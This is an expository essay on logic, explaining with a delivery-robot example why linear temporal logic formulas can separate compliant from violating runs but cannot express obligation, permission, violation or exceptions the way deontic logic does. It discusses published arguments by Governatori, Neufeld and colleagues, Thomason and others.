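# Why a temporal-logic constraint is not a full norm: permission, violation and reparation

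## What do temporal logic and deontic logic each describe?

Temporal logic and deontic logic are families of formal languages that extend propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Temporal logic adds operators for time, so that a formula can be true now because of something that happens later. Deontic logic (from a Greek word for duty) adds operators for what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. Philosophers made deontic logic a full branch of symbolic logic in the 1950s, to study which conclusions follow when people reason about duties. Computer scientists took up temporal logic in the 1970s to prove that programs behave correctly. Both logics are relevant when somebody wants a machine to obey rules. An engineer can write "the robot never enters the operating theatre" as a temporal formula and build software that makes the robot comply. Logicians disagree about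 whether the engineer has thereby given the robot a norm, in the sense in which a statute or a hospital regulation is a norm, and the disagreement depends on details of both logics.

### Runs and formulas

The temporal logic discussed here is mostly linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula is true or false of a run, which is an infinite sequence of states that a system passes through. Papers also call a run a path or a trace. LTL describes each state only by which atomic facts are true in it. The designer chooses these facts beforehand, and no formula can depend on anything the designer left out.

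Consider a delivery robot that takes a parcel from a depot, over a road crossing with a traffic light, to a customer's door. Five atomic facts are enough to describe it: depot (the robot is in the depot), parcel (it has the parcel on board), red (the light at the crossing is red), crossing (the robot is on the crossing) and door (it is at the customer's door). One possible run looks like this:

| State | Atomic facts true in it |
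|---|---|
| s0 | depot, parcel |
| s1 | parcel, red |
| s2 | parcel, crossing |
| s3 | door |
| s4 and every later state | depot |

The robot sets off, waits at a red light, crosses, hands over the parcel at s3 and afterwards stands in the depot for ever.

LTL combines atomic facts by means of the usual connectives and four temporal operators. Every formula has a truth value at each position on a run, and the run as a whole satisfies the formula when the formula is true at the first state. At a given position,

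- Xφ ("next") is true when φ is true at the following state;
- Fφ ("eventually") is true when φ is true at this state or at some later one;
- Gφ ("always") is true when φ is true at this state and at all later ones;
- φ U ψ ("until") is true when ψ is true at this state or some later one, and φ is true at every state from this one up to, but not necessarily including, that one.

Two of the four temporal operators are enough, because F and G can be defined from the other two. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni about teaching norms to learning agents, defines Fφ as ⊤ U φ, where ⊤ is a formula that is true everywhere, and Gφ as ¬F¬φ, which means that φ never fails.

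The first formula, G(red → ¬crossing), means "whenever the light is red, the robot is not on the crossing". A run satisfies it if the conditional is true at every state. In this run, the light is red only at s1, and the robot is not on the crossing then. At every other state the "if" part is false, which makes the conditional true by the ordinary rule for "if … then". The run therefore satisfies the formula.

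The formula parcel U door is true on this run because the robot is at the door at s3 and the parcel is on board at s0, s1 and s2. Until requires the second part to happen, so parcel U door is false on a run where the robot stays in the depot for ever with the parcel on board. Logicians therefore also use a weak until, written W, and parcel W door is true on that run.

Operators can nest, and their order matters. In the run in the table, F door is true because the robot reaches the door once, at s3. GF door means that at every point, the robot is at the door then or later. This is false because the robot never returns to the door after s3. G(parcel → F door) is true because the robot has the parcel only at s0, s1 and s2, all before it reaches the door.

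If the light instead turns red while the robot is halfway across, red and crossing are both true at s2. The conditional fails there, so G(red → ¬crossing) is false of the run, and nothing at a later state can make it true. The robot still delivers the parcel and goes home.

A robot has many possible runs, since lights change and people step into the road. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori 2014), the paper that set off the present dispute, gives the usual rule for evaluating a system by its runs. A formula is true at a state of the system when it is true of every run that starts there, so a system satisfies a formula when all its runs do. Any single run satisfies either a formula or its negation. But if the robot delivers on some runs and breaks down in the depot on others, the system satisfies neither F door nor ¬F door.

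Pnueli (1977) introduced the approach to computer science in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. Earlier methods for proving programs correct dealt mainly with programs that take an input, compute a result and halt. An operating system does not normally halt, and its correctness depends on its whole execution. Pnueli singled out two kinds of property. An invariance holds in every state of every possible execution; for example, two programs never use a shared resource at the same moment. An eventuality links one event to a later one, as when every request eventually receives a response. He wrote it as G(p → Fq), the same pattern as the parcel formula above. He took F and G from an older logic of tenses but counted the present as part of the future. His examples were programs, but he defined a system broadly enough to count robot-driving programs as instances. His language did not yet include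 X and U. According to *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991), Pnueli's logic had only one temporal notion, "forever", and was too weak to describe programs completely, so later logics added "next", "until" and others.

Unlike operating systems, many tasks end. LTLf, a variant of LTL for such tasks, keeps the same operators but applies them to finite runs. "Always" then means up to the last state, and "eventually" means before the run is over. The last state has no successor, so Xφ is false there whatever φ is. Some formulas change meaning considerably. On an infinite run, GF depot is true when the robot is in the depot infinitely often. On a finite run, it is true exactly when the robot is in the depot in the last state, so it is true if the run in the table stops at s4 and false if it stops at s3.

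### Obligation, permission and violation

Temporal logic describes what happens. A temporal formula can distinguish a run on which the robot crosses at red from one on which it waits, but it has no operator for marking one as right and the other as wrong. Deontic logic has such operators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) names Georg Henrik von Wright, whose first papers on the subject appeared in 1951, as the central figure in its modern beginnings. It also describes the scheme that most systems share, in which one notion, usually obligation, is basic and the others are defined from it. If O(p) means that p is obligatory, then p is forbidden when O(¬p) holds, and permitted when O(¬p) does not hold. If duties never conflict, every proposition is exactly one of obligatory, forbidden or optional.

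The standard semantics for these operators uses possible worlds, which are complete alternative ways things might be. Relative to the actual world, some worlds are acceptable and others are not. A proposition is obligatory when it is true in all the acceptable worlds, and permitted when it is true in at least one. The actual world need not be one of the acceptable worlds, so O(p) can be true while p is false. This is as it should be, since people do break their obligations.

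Most rules apply only under some condition. Logicians write such a rule as a conditional obligation, O(p|q), meaning that p is obligatory when q holds. The robot's traffic rule is O(¬crossing|red), a conditional prohibition, which is an obligation not to do something. When the condition is true, the unconditional obligation follows, so at a red light the robot is obliged to stay off the crossing. Logicians call this step factual detachment.

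Neufeld and colleagues use these notions to define when a run breaks a rule. A state violates O(p|q) if q is true in it and p is not. A run violates O(p|q) if it contains at least one violating state, and otherwise it complies. The run in the table complies with O(¬crossing|red). The altered run, with the light red at s2, violates it only at s2. A run in which the light is never red also complies, because the rule never applies.

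By the same definition, nobody can violate a permission. A robot that may use the lift but takes the ramp has broken no norm. Permissions would have little function if "permitted" meant only "not forbidden", and von Wright came to think that it often means more. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of *Norm and Action*, he distinguished weak from strong permission. An act is weakly permitted when no norm forbids it. It is strongly permitted when, in addition, the authority that issues the norms has made it subject to a norm, which roughly means that the authority has considered the act and decided to allow it. He argued that no lawgiver can list every kind of act in advance, because new skills and institutions create new ones. For example, nobody could get drunk before people discovered how to distil alcohol. Acts that no lawgiver has considered are therefore only weakly permitted, and von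 Wright held that a weak permission is not a norm.

If no regulation mentions sounding a chime at the customer's door, the delivery robot is weakly permitted to chime. If the traffic code contains the clause "a delivery robot may cross at red when a police officer waves it on", that clause is a strong permission. It makes an exception to a prohibition that would otherwise apply, and strong permission matters to the argument about LTL mainly because it creates such exceptions. A logic can express weak permission as soon as it can express the absence of an obligation, whereas a strong permission is a rule in its own right and changes which obligations are in force.

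### Duties in time

Neufeld and colleagues point out that the obligation operator has no temporal dimension of its own. Their definition of violation treats every duty as a standing one, so p must hold at every moment when q holds. Actual duties differ in their timing, and researchers who check business processes against regulations have classified them on that basis.

A punctual obligation is in force at a single point in time. Von Wright's example is the order to open the window now; for the robot, it might be a duty to stop at the instant a child steps in front of it. Other obligations are in force over an interval, and they differ in how much of the interval the required state of affairs must fill. *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (2020) defines a maintenance obligation as one whose requirement must hold in every state until the deadline.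 A duty to keep the lid of the parcel box locked until the robot reaches the door is a maintenance obligation. An achievement obligation is met if the requirement holds in at least one state in the interval. For example, a robot that must deliver by six o'clock may do so at any moment before then. Similarly, von Wright's traveller, told by the authorities to report to the police within a week, may go today or tomorrow.

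The timing of an obligation also determines when it is breached. The robot breaches a punctual obligation at the one moment the obligation applies, and a maintenance obligation at the first lapse. An observer cannot call an achievement obligation breached before its deadline, because the robot may still fulfil it until then. If the obligation has no deadline, an observer cannot call it breached at any moment of an infinite run, because the parcel may still arrive later. On a finite run, the end of the run serves as the deadline.

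*Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) draws two distinctions among achievement obligations that matter in legal practice. An obligation is preemptive if a person can fulfil it before it comes into force, and perdurant if it remains in force after it is breached. Suppose the robot must upload its log by midnight, and this duty begins at the end of each shift. The duty is preemptive if an upload during the shift counts, and perdurant if a robot that has missed midnight must still upload the log. According to *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014), checking whether a preemptive obligation has been met requires looking at the states before it began as well as those inside its interval, while for a non-preemptive one only the states inside the interval count. Each of these duties needs a different temporal formula to identify its violations.

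### Agents that learn

These robots often learn their behaviour by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The standard model of their situation is the labelled Markov decision process, or labelled MDP, which consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function P, a reward function R and a labelling function L. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. R(s, a) is the numerical reward for taking a in s. L assigns to each state the set of atomic facts true in it, so any sequence of states gives a run that LTL formulas can describe. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means searching for a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time. Because transitions are probabilistic, a fixed policy can produce many different runs. Engineers who want the agent to respect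 a formula therefore usually look for a policy that makes the formula true with the highest probability, rather than one that makes it true on every run.

Governatori suggests that engineers came to write agents' constraints in LTL partly because model checking, which automatically tests a system against a temporal formula, had already worked well on large industrial systems. Neufeld and colleagues add that attaching a separate penalty to each bad act does not scale to large environments, whereas well-tested methods can turn a single LTL formula into a policy.

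Exactly the same runs satisfy the formula G(red → ¬crossing) and comply with the conditional prohibition O(¬crossing|red). In *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) hold that LTL is a suitable language for specifying norms if a formula separates the compliant runs from the violating ones. Governatori doubts this. He argues that obligations and prohibitions differ from other constraints because breaching them does not produce an inconsistency, and one breach can call for another act that makes it good. He also argues that permissions help determine which obligations are in force. If an engineer gives the robot only the formula, is that constraint a norm?

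## Why does "it will always be so" not mean "it ought to be so"?

The first reason is that G covers the present as well as the future, so Gp entails p. An obligation that p does not entail p, since the robot can be obliged to stay off the crossing and still be on it.

Von Wright discussed this difference in *New Studies in Deontic Logic*, a collection edited by Hilpinen (1981). He had modelled his first deontic logic on the logic of necessity, and many laws seemed to carry over. For example, "p and q" is necessary exactly when p and q are each necessary, and he took the same to hold of obligation. But in the logic of necessity, whatever is necessary is true, and von Wright held that a sound deontic logic must reject the corresponding law, Op → p, and keep only the weaker law that whatever is obligatory is permitted. G is a kind of necessity: truth at every moment from now on. It satisfies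 the weaker law, because Gp entails Fp, but it also satisfies the stronger one, because Gp entails p, so it cannot mean "ought".

Governatori writes that "violations do not result in inconsistencies". Let A stand for "the robot is on the crossing while the light is red". As a temporal-logic constraint, the traffic rule is G¬A. If A happens, the rule and the fact together give G¬A ∧ A, which is false at every position of every run. If the rule is instead a prohibition of A, it is consistent with A, and the two together describe an ordinary offence that a court can try.

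Anything follows from a contradiction. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) argues on this ground that temporal logic alone cannot tell a self-driving car what to do after it has broken a rule. Suppose the town adds that a robot which breaks the red-light rule must afterwards report to the depot. With G¬A as the prohibition, this becomes (G¬A ∧ A) → F report. No run makes the "if" part true, so every run satisfies the formula, including runs on which the robot crosses at red and never reports. Every run also satisfies (G¬A ∧ A) → G¬report, which would require a robot that breaks the rule never to report.

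Reading G as "ought" also makes duties hold at the wrong times. Suppose the light turns red while the robot is halfway across, at s2. G¬A is false at s0, s1 and s2, because a breach is happening or still to come, and true from s3 onwards. If G¬A meant "crossing at red is forbidden", the prohibition would begin only after the robot's last breach. Similarly, G depot is true from s4 onwards, so the robot would have a duty to stay in the depot for ever, which nobody has imposed. Evaluating the formula over all runs of the system does not help, because G¬A is then true at a state only if no run from that state contains a breach. The prohibition would hold only in states from which the robot could not break it.

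Shea-Blymyer and Abbas separate four statements about a car: it will change lanes, it sees to it that it changes lanes, it can change lanes, and it ought to change lanes. A car that skids on a slippery patch changes lanes without seeing to it that it does, and a car that ought to change lanes may stay in its lane. Of these four statements, LTL has operators only for the first, which is about what will happen.

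### A standard that a run can fail

The best reply is that an engineer who uses a formula as a specification does not assert it. The contradiction G¬A ∧ A arises only if someone claims that both parts are true of the same run. Governatori describes compliance checking in roughly this way, with formulas representing both the agent's behaviour and the constraints on it, and the agent complying if all the formulas are consistent. But engineers can treat the specification separately from the description of what the program does. When they find that a program leaves some request without a response, they conclude that the program has a fault, keep the specification and test the next version against it. Likewise, we can say that G¬A is false of the run in which the robot crossed at red without contradicting ourselves.

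Alechina, Dastani and Logan give this reply in an article in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, a journal issue edited by Villata (2018). They start from the common view of norms as "standards of behaviour" and require only that a formula separate the runs that obey a norm from those that violate it. They say Governatori's argument refutes only a translation of "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true", which they would have expected to fail. They object that people now cite his paper against temporal logic in general. Governatori concedes that he has shown only that one formalisation fails, not that LTL itself does. Neither side defends G as a translation of "ought", but they disagree about whether a formula needs to translate "ought" at all.

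Alechina and colleagues also distinguish two ways of enforcing a norm. Under regimentation, the designer makes breaches impossible, for example by building the norm into the agent's decisions or by undoing the effects of a forbidden act. G¬A is then true of every run, so it describes what the system does as well as what it should do. Under sanctioning, the designer leaves the agent able to break the norm and responds afterwards, so G¬A is false of some runs and the enforcer uses it to find them. The formula is the same in both cases, and would be the same if a forecaster wrote it as a prediction about careful robots, so it is people's use of the formula that makes it a norm.

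This answers the charge of contradiction, but LTL still does not express the "ought". It has symbols for what is true along a run, not for the standard that applies to that run. An LTL formula can therefore express that a norm is in force, has lapsed or has an exception only by listing the facts on which these things depend.

### An impossibility proof

Neufeld and colleagues tried to turn this limitation into a theorem. They distinguish two ways to represent a norm in LTL. An explicit representation is an LTL formula that behaves as the obligation does in deontic logic. An implicit representation, which they call a compliance specification, is a formula true of exactly the runs that comply. In *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld (2023) uses this distinction to explain the dispute between Governatori, who wants norms to be expressible as rules, and Alechina and colleagues,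 who are content to describe the behaviour that violates none.

The theorem is that explicit representation is impossible. In the proof, Obl(p, q) is the LTL formula that is supposed to represent O(p|q), "p is obligatory when q holds".

1. Suppose that Obl(p, q) directly represents O(p|q), and that a run complies with O(p|q) if and only if it satisfies Obl(p, q).
2. Suppose also that there is at least one obligation with which at least one run complies. Call the run σ.
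3. Since σ complies with O(p|q), σ satisfies Obl(p, q).
4. Since Obl(p, q) represents "p is obligatory when q holds", its negation ¬Obl(p, q) should represent "p is not obligatory when q holds", which is a permission.
5. No run can violate a permission, so σ complies with this one.
6. Therefore σ satisfies ¬Obl(p, q).
7. So σ satisfies both a formula and its negation, which is impossible.

The second assumption is harmless, since there is little point in giving an agent obligations it can never meet. The doubtful step is the inference from "σ complies with the permission" to "σ satisfies ¬Obl(p, q)". The opening assumption links compliance to truth only for obligations, and a permission is not an obligation, so the proof must also assume that a run satisfies ¬Obl(p, q) if and only if it complies with the permission. Neufeld and colleagues do not state this assumption, so it has to come from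 the phrase "directly represents".

Without that assumption, the proof fails, and there is a simple counterexample. The formula G(q → p) is true of exactly the runs that comply with O(p|q), as the opening assumption requires. Its negation, F(q ∧ ¬p), means that at some point q holds and p does not. This is false on a compliant run, and no contradiction follows. But the negation means "somebody breaks the norm", not "there is no such norm", so G(q → p) fails as an explicit representation.

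If we grant the missing assumption, the conclusion follows. Every run complies with a permission, so every run satisfies ¬Obl(p, q). Then no run satisfies Obl(p, q), so no run complies with the obligation. The same holds for every obligation, which contradicts the assumption that somebody can comply with some obligation.

The argument does not depend on time, because the proof uses no temporal operator, only the classical rule that a formula and its negation are never true together. The same proof would work for propositional logic, first-order logic and temporal logics richer than LTL. It would also work for a deontic logic if anyone equated the truth of O(p|q) with compliance. Deontic logicians do not, because O(p) can be true in a world where p is false. Neufeld and colleagues come close to this diagnosis when they remark, after the proof, that p cannot be both obligatory and not obligatory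 under the same condition, yet a run can comply with each of the two norms separately, because one of them cannot be broken. The theorem therefore concerns the difference between truth and compliance, and it shows that LTL cannot meet a demand that ordinary deontic logics do not meet either.

A different argument does rely on a feature of LTL, and it needs no premise about permissions. Suppose two towns have identical roads and lights, but only one forbids robots to cross at red. The robot makes the same run in both, crossing at red at s2. The same atomic facts are true in the same order, so every LTL formula has the same truth value on both runs. But the robot has committed an offence in only one town. So no LTL formula over these facts is true exactly when crossing at red is forbidden. A designer could add "forbidden" to the list of atomic facts, alongside "red", but somebody would then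 have to work out, outside the logic, which states should carry that label.

The argument about the two towns does not count against implicit representation, because only the engineer in the first town tests the run against G(red → ¬crossing). After their proof, Neufeld and colleagues likewise give up on an LTL operator that means "obligatory" but keep the requirement that a formula be true of exactly the compliant runs. G(q → p) meets that requirement for a single obligation, but Neufeld is more cautious about a whole code of norms, since some sets of runs cannot be described by any LTL formula.

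### An "ought" founded on time

Governatori traces the debate back to Thomason's *Deontic Logic as Founded on Tense Logic* (1981), which, despite its title, does not reduce "ought" to "always". Thomason claimed that deciding which laws of obligation are valid requires a theory of time. In his logic, time branches, so several futures are open at any moment, and a relation selects the futures that would be acceptable moral choices. OA is true when A is true in all of those futures. An LTL formula is evaluated along a single run, whereas the truth of OA depends on alternatives to that run.

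Even this operator cannot represent a breach that is happening now. All the futures open at a moment share the same present, so a statement A about the present is true in all of them or in none. If at least one future is acceptable, OA is then true exactly when A is. Thomason accepted the inference from A to OA for people who are deliberating, because they are choosing among futures that are still open, but he rejected it for people who are passing judgement.

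Thomason gives the example of a man who promises his wife at three o'clock to buy dog food by four, then spends all his money on bubble gum and comic books. At a quarter to four, "you ought to get the dog food" is still true as a judgement on him, but it is useless as advice. The sensible advice is to tell his wife that he won't have it. To evaluate judgements, Thomason goes back to an earlier moment, when the man could still have kept his promise, and considers the moments that ought to have come about in place of the actual one. A robot on the crossing at red is in the same position, because the right advice is that it ought to get off the crossing, even though it is true as a judgement that it ought not to be there.

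Shea-Blymyer and Abbas arrived at a similar design for self-driving cars. They adopt a logic by Horty that contains LTL and uses branching time. It gives each possible history a numerical value, and an agent ought to bring about whatever all of its best actions guarantee. In *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), the same logic also covers permission to drive assertively. Like Thomason, they use temporal logic to describe what happens and add the "ought" separately, though they base it on these values and he bases it on a choice of acceptable futures.

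### Rules about other rules

An engineer who uses plain LTL has neither of these. That does not matter as long as each norm depends only on facts such as the colour of a light. But legal codes also contain rules with normative conditions, such as "if A is permitted, so is D" and "if somebody has broken the prohibition of A, they must do B". Governatori's test case, a fictional privacy act, contains both kinds. He stresses that "A happened" and "A happened in breach of a prohibition" are different conditions. A duty to destroy illegally collected personal data does not oblige a company with a court order to destroy data that it collected lawfully.

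LTL can state such rules only after somebody replaces the normative condition with the facts that bring it about. Suppose the police officer's wave is the only exception to the red-light rule, and the town also rules that a robot may use the tram lane only if it is permitted to cross at red. With the atomic facts tram (the robot is in the tram lane) and wave (an officer is waving it on), the engineer correctly writes G((red ∧ crossing) → wave) for the first rule and G(tram → wave) for the second. If the town later permits robots with medical supplies to cross at red as well, the engineer has to change both formulas, although the tram-lane rule is the same. The second formula doesn't show that the tram-lane rule depends on the red-light rule, so the engineer has to remember this.

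Governatori foresaw this use of LTL and called it useless, for two reasons. First, people must work out which norms hold and which runs break them before they have a formula. Second, if they derive the formulas from the system that they then check, the check always succeeds and is uninformative. The second reason does not apply to the tram-lane formula, which comes from the town's code and which a badly built robot can fail. The first reason is sound, because the reasoning from the text of a rule to the set of compliant runs, which people hire lawyers to do, takes place before LTL is used.

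Neufeld and colleagues automate that reasoning with a deontic logic. Their program goes through every possible set of atomic facts, and for each set a theorem prover works out which obligations are in force and whether the facts meet them. If the facts do not, the program marks the set as bad. The final formula is a conjunction that keeps the agent out of all the bad sets. The robot's five original facts give 32 sets, and the red-light rule makes eight of them bad, those containing both red and crossing. The number of sets doubles with each added fact, but the program has to run only once, before the agent is trained.

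The last step, the translation into LTL, mishandles exceptions. In the formula as Neufeld prints it, each conjunct lists the facts present in a bad set and omits the absent ones. If the officer's wave makes crossing at red lawful, the set with just red and crossing is still bad, and its conjunct is G¬(red ∧ crossing). This also forbids the robot to cross when the officer waves it on. The theorem prover applies the permission correctly, but the translation into LTL drops it. Including the absent facts fixes this, because the conjunct then excludes crossing at red only when nobody is waving.

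## Can a temporal formula grant a permission?

The town's traffic code lets a robot cross at red when an officer waves it on. To keep this clause, an engineer might try to write it as a separate LTL formula using the operator F. In standard deontic logic, P(p), "p is permitted", is short for ¬O(¬p), and in LTL, Fp is likewise equivalent to ¬G¬p. Logicians call such pairs of operators duals. If G¬p prohibits p, then its negation, Fp, seems to permit it.

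The resemblance goes further, since whatever is obligatory is permitted, and Gp likewise entails Fp. Governatori points out that the two laws have the same source. The deontic law holds if every world has at least one acceptable alternative, and a system used to evaluate LTL formulas must likewise give every state at least one successor. He therefore used G for prohibitions and F for permissions when he translated his fictional privacy act into LTL. He had doubts about F, but he argued that it is "the natural choice" for anyone who takes a permission to be the lack of a contrary obligation. He also saw no other candidate, and LTL would have no permissions without one.

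### From "may" to "will"

Suppose the customer's building has a lift and a ramp, and the house rules include "a delivery robot may use the lift". With F as permission, the rule becomes F lift, which means that the robot uses the lift at some point. A robot that always takes the ramp makes this formula false, so anyone who checks its runs against the rules will find a violation, although the robot has only left a permission unused. F lift is also the formula for an achievement obligation with no deadline, "the robot must use the lift at some time", so it does not distinguish "may" from "must". A robot that is free to use the lift or not has two permissions, and F lift ∧ F¬lift requires it to use the lift at some point and not use it at another.

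Suppose an officer can permit the robot to cross at red by waving it on, and let wave be the atomic fact that an officer is doing so. The obvious formula is G(wave → F(red ∧ crossing)), which requires the robot to cross at red at the time of any wave or later. A cautious robot that always waits for green violates this formula if an officer ever waves. A robot that ignores the officer and crosses at red the next day, when no officer is there, satisfies it. If the engineer also keeps G(red → ¬crossing), the two formulas contradict each other on every run on which an officer waves, so a clause meant to give the robot more freedom leaves it no lawful way to behave.

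¬O(¬p) means that no norm prohibits p, whereas ¬G¬p, which is equivalent to Fp, means that p happens at some point in the run. Looking at all the runs of a system instead of one comes closer to permission, but it still describes only what the robot can do. If a system fails G¬lift, the robot uses the lift on at least one run and doesn't have to use it on every run. A robot that can reach the lift button has such a run even if the house rules forbid it to press the button. LTL also cannot express "on at least one run". Neufeld and colleagues call F semantically incompatible with weak permission, and Governatori "fully" agrees that counterintuitive results are to be expected when an operator suited to achievement obligations is used to represent permission.

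### A constraint that excludes nothing

Another approach gives each norm a formula that is true of exactly the runs that comply with it. No run can break a permission, so the formula for any permission is true of every run, as ⊤ is. Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues (2008) take this view in *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance*, a paper on checking the records of American blood banks against federal rules, and write that runs "vacuously conform to permissions". But then the permission to use the lift and the permission to cross on an officer's wave have the same formula, and adding it to a specification changes nothing. The officer's clause, however, makes some crossings lawful that were offences before.

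No cleverer formula would do better. Let Runs(φ) be the set of runs that satisfy φ, and suppose that φ is the specification of the traffic code before the town adds the officer's clause. The engineer writes some formula ψ for the new clause and adds it to the specification, which gives φ ∧ ψ. A run satisfies a conjunction only if it satisfies both parts, so

Runs(φ ∧ ψ) = Runs(φ) ∩ Runs(ψ) ⊆ Runs(φ).

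Take a run σ on which the robot crosses on red at s2 while an officer waves it on, and otherwise behaves well. Under the old code σ contains an offence, so it is not in Runs(φ). Under the new code σ is lawful, but it is not in Runs(φ ∧ ψ) for any ψ, because adding a formula can only shrink the set of accepted runs or leave it unchanged. The town's clause has to enlarge that set.

The argument uses only the meaning of "and", so it applies to propositional and first-order logic as well as LTL. These logics are monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from some premises still follows when we add more. Legal reasoning is defeasible, meaning that new premises can remove a conclusion. For example, "The robot must not cross" follows from the red light and the original code, but no longer follows once we add that an officer is waving and that the code has a clause about officers.

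An engineer could try "or" instead, since φ ∨ ψ accepts more runs than φ. But a disjunction applies to whole runs, and the officer excuses only one crossing. G(red → ¬crossing) ∨ F wave would excuse every crossing at red on any run where an officer waves once. For φ ∨ ψ to accept exactly the lawful runs, ψ would have to accept σ and reject any run with both a waved and an unwaved crossing at red. ψ would then already contain the traffic rule and its exception, so the engineer could drop φ.

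This argument applies only to adding formulas. The amended code may still have a compliance specification, but getting one requires changing the old formula.

### Writing the exception into the rule

Neufeld and colleagues describe the usual way of doing this. Suppose the code contains an unconditional obligation O(p) and a strong permission of ¬p when q holds. The engineer replaces the pair with a single obligation, O(p|¬q), whose compliance specification is G(¬q → p). For the robot, p is "the robot is not crossing at red" and q is "an officer is waving it on", which gives

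G(¬wave → ¬(red ∧ crossing)).

At s2 on σ, the officer is waving, so the "if" part is false there and the formula holds on σ. It still fails on any run where the robot crosses at red without a wave. A robot that waits despite the wave also satisfies the formula, so the permission has not become a duty. If the rule already has a condition, as in O(¬crossing|red), adding the negated exception to that condition gives O(¬crossing|red ∧ ¬wave).

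Governatori's sketch of the procedure turns G¬A, with an exception when C holds, into ¬C → G¬A. Because the condition is outside the G, only the first state of the run decides whether the exception applies. If the robot is in the depot at s0 and no officer is there, the formula forbids every later crossing at red, even when an officer waves the robot through. If an officer happened to wave at s0, the robot would be free of the rule for the rest of the run. Governatori offers the procedure only as an illustration, and it causes no problem where the condition never changes, but an exception that comes and goes has to be inside the G.

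An exception can have its own exceptions. Suppose the town adds that an officer's wave does not count while a pedestrian is on the crossing, and let r be "a pedestrian is on the crossing". The permission now applies only when q ∧ ¬r holds. The prohibition applies whenever the permission does not, so its condition is ¬(q ∧ ¬r), or equivalently ¬q ∨ r. The specification becomes G((¬q ∨ r) → p). The table shows the status of a crossing at red at each stage of the town's legislation.

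| Other facts true at that moment | Prohibition only | With the officer's clause | With the pedestrian clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | breach | breach | breach |
| officer waving | breach | lawful | lawful |
| officer waving, pedestrian on the crossing | breach | lawful | breach |
| pedestrian on the crossing | breach | breach | breach |

The pedestrian clause only adds a restriction, so the engineer could have added it as a conjunct without changing the old formula. G(¬q → p) ∧ G((q ∧ r) → p) is equivalent to G((¬q ∨ r) → p). Only clauses that grant a permission force a rewrite. If the town then decides that an officer standing on the crossing does not count as a pedestrian, the engineer must again change an existing formula, this time by finding the conjunct G((q ∧ r) → p) and weakening it.

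This becomes laborious with a real regulation. Dinesh and colleagues quote a US Food and Drug Administration rule that blood banks must test every donation for hepatitis B, and a companion statement that they are not required to test donations of source plasma, a blood component. Together, they require a bank to test every donation that is not source plasma. For a single donation, we can write this as G((donation ∧ ¬plasma) → F tested). Dinesh and colleagues also consider a rule that banks must use a screening test kit for this test. That rule applies only where the first one requires a test, so a bank that chooses to test source plasma may use any kit. The exemption for source plasma therefore has to go into the formula for test kits as well. As with the tram-lane rule, any later exemption has to go into both formulas.

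The full version of the testing rule has six exceptions, and further statements qualify these. One statement can also be an exception to several others. Dinesh and colleagues conclude that a single obligation derived from such a text can be exponentially larger than the text. Suppose there are eleven statements, and each of the first ten refers to the next one twice. Replacing every reference with the statement it refers to produces a formula with 1,024 copies of the last statement. Dinesh and colleagues therefore advise against deriving a single obligation and instead extend LTL with permissions and references between statements.

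Neufeld and colleagues call the rewriting "tedious, but not impossible", and they are right for a fixed code over a fixed list of facts. Their program automates it. But when the code changes, the engineer has to return to the legal text or run the program again on the amended code, because the old specification does not record which of its conditions came from which clause.

### Express permission and silence

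Compiling exceptions into conditions also removes a distinction in the text of the code. Suppose one town forbids crossing at red but expressly permits it when an officer waves. A neighbouring town forbids crossing at red when no officer is waving, and its code doesn't mention waved crossings. In von Wright's terms, a waved crossing is strongly permitted in the first town and only weakly permitted in the second. Both codes compile to the formula G(¬wave → ¬(red ∧ crossing)), so the same runs comply in both towns.

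The difference between the towns matters when the law changes. Suppose both pass a new rule that robots must stay off the crossing on market days. In the second town, nothing in the code conflicts with this rule, so a robot must wait on a market day even if an officer waves it on. In the first town, the rule conflicts with an express permission, and the outcome depends on which of them prevails. An engineer who works only with formulas adds G(market → ¬crossing) in both towns and gets the same specification twice, which is wrong for the first town if the permission prevails. Two codes can therefore share a compliance specification and need different ones after the same amendment. The specification is enough for a robot that only has to follow today's code, but the people who maintain the code also need its text.

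In *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) explicitly give permission this role. They hold that a strong permission makes sense even when the code contains no prohibition for it to override, because it can stop later prohibitions from taking effect. They work in Defeasible Logic, where a rule's conclusion holds unless a conflicting rule defeats it, and a ranking decides some conflicts. If somebody adds a prohibition that conflicts with an explicit permission, the prohibition does not follow from the enlarged code unless the code ranks it higher. A new rule can therefore cancel an old conclusion, which a new conjunct in LTL can never do.

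Their logic has three kinds of rule that bear on permission. An obligation rule, such as "on weekends with high air pollution, do not use private cars", produces an obligation when its condition holds. A permissive rule, such as "in an emergency, one may use the car", produces a permission and can defeat the obligation rule. A defeater also blocks a contrary obligation but produces no conclusion of its own. Governatori and colleagues explain why a drafter should not write an exception as an obligation rule. Suppose one rule forbids U-turns at traffic lights, and the drafter adds an exception that obliges drivers to make a U-turn where there is a "U-turn permitted" sign. If the exception outranks the prohibition, every driver who reaches the sign must turn round. F contains the same mistake about the lift, but here the mistake arises in a logic designed for norms.

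In the same logic, an act is weakly permitted when the code does not yield a prohibition of it. This can happen because the code has no rule about the act or because its rules conflict. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a park whose rules forbid vehicles to enter and require them to enter in an emergency, with no ranking between the two rules. For an ambulance driver in an emergency, the rules cancel each other, so neither the prohibition nor the obligation follows, and entering and staying out are both weakly permitted. In LTL, the same two rules become G((park ∧ vehicle) → ¬enter) and G((park ∧ emergency) → enter), and no run on which an emergency vehicle reaches the park satisfies both.

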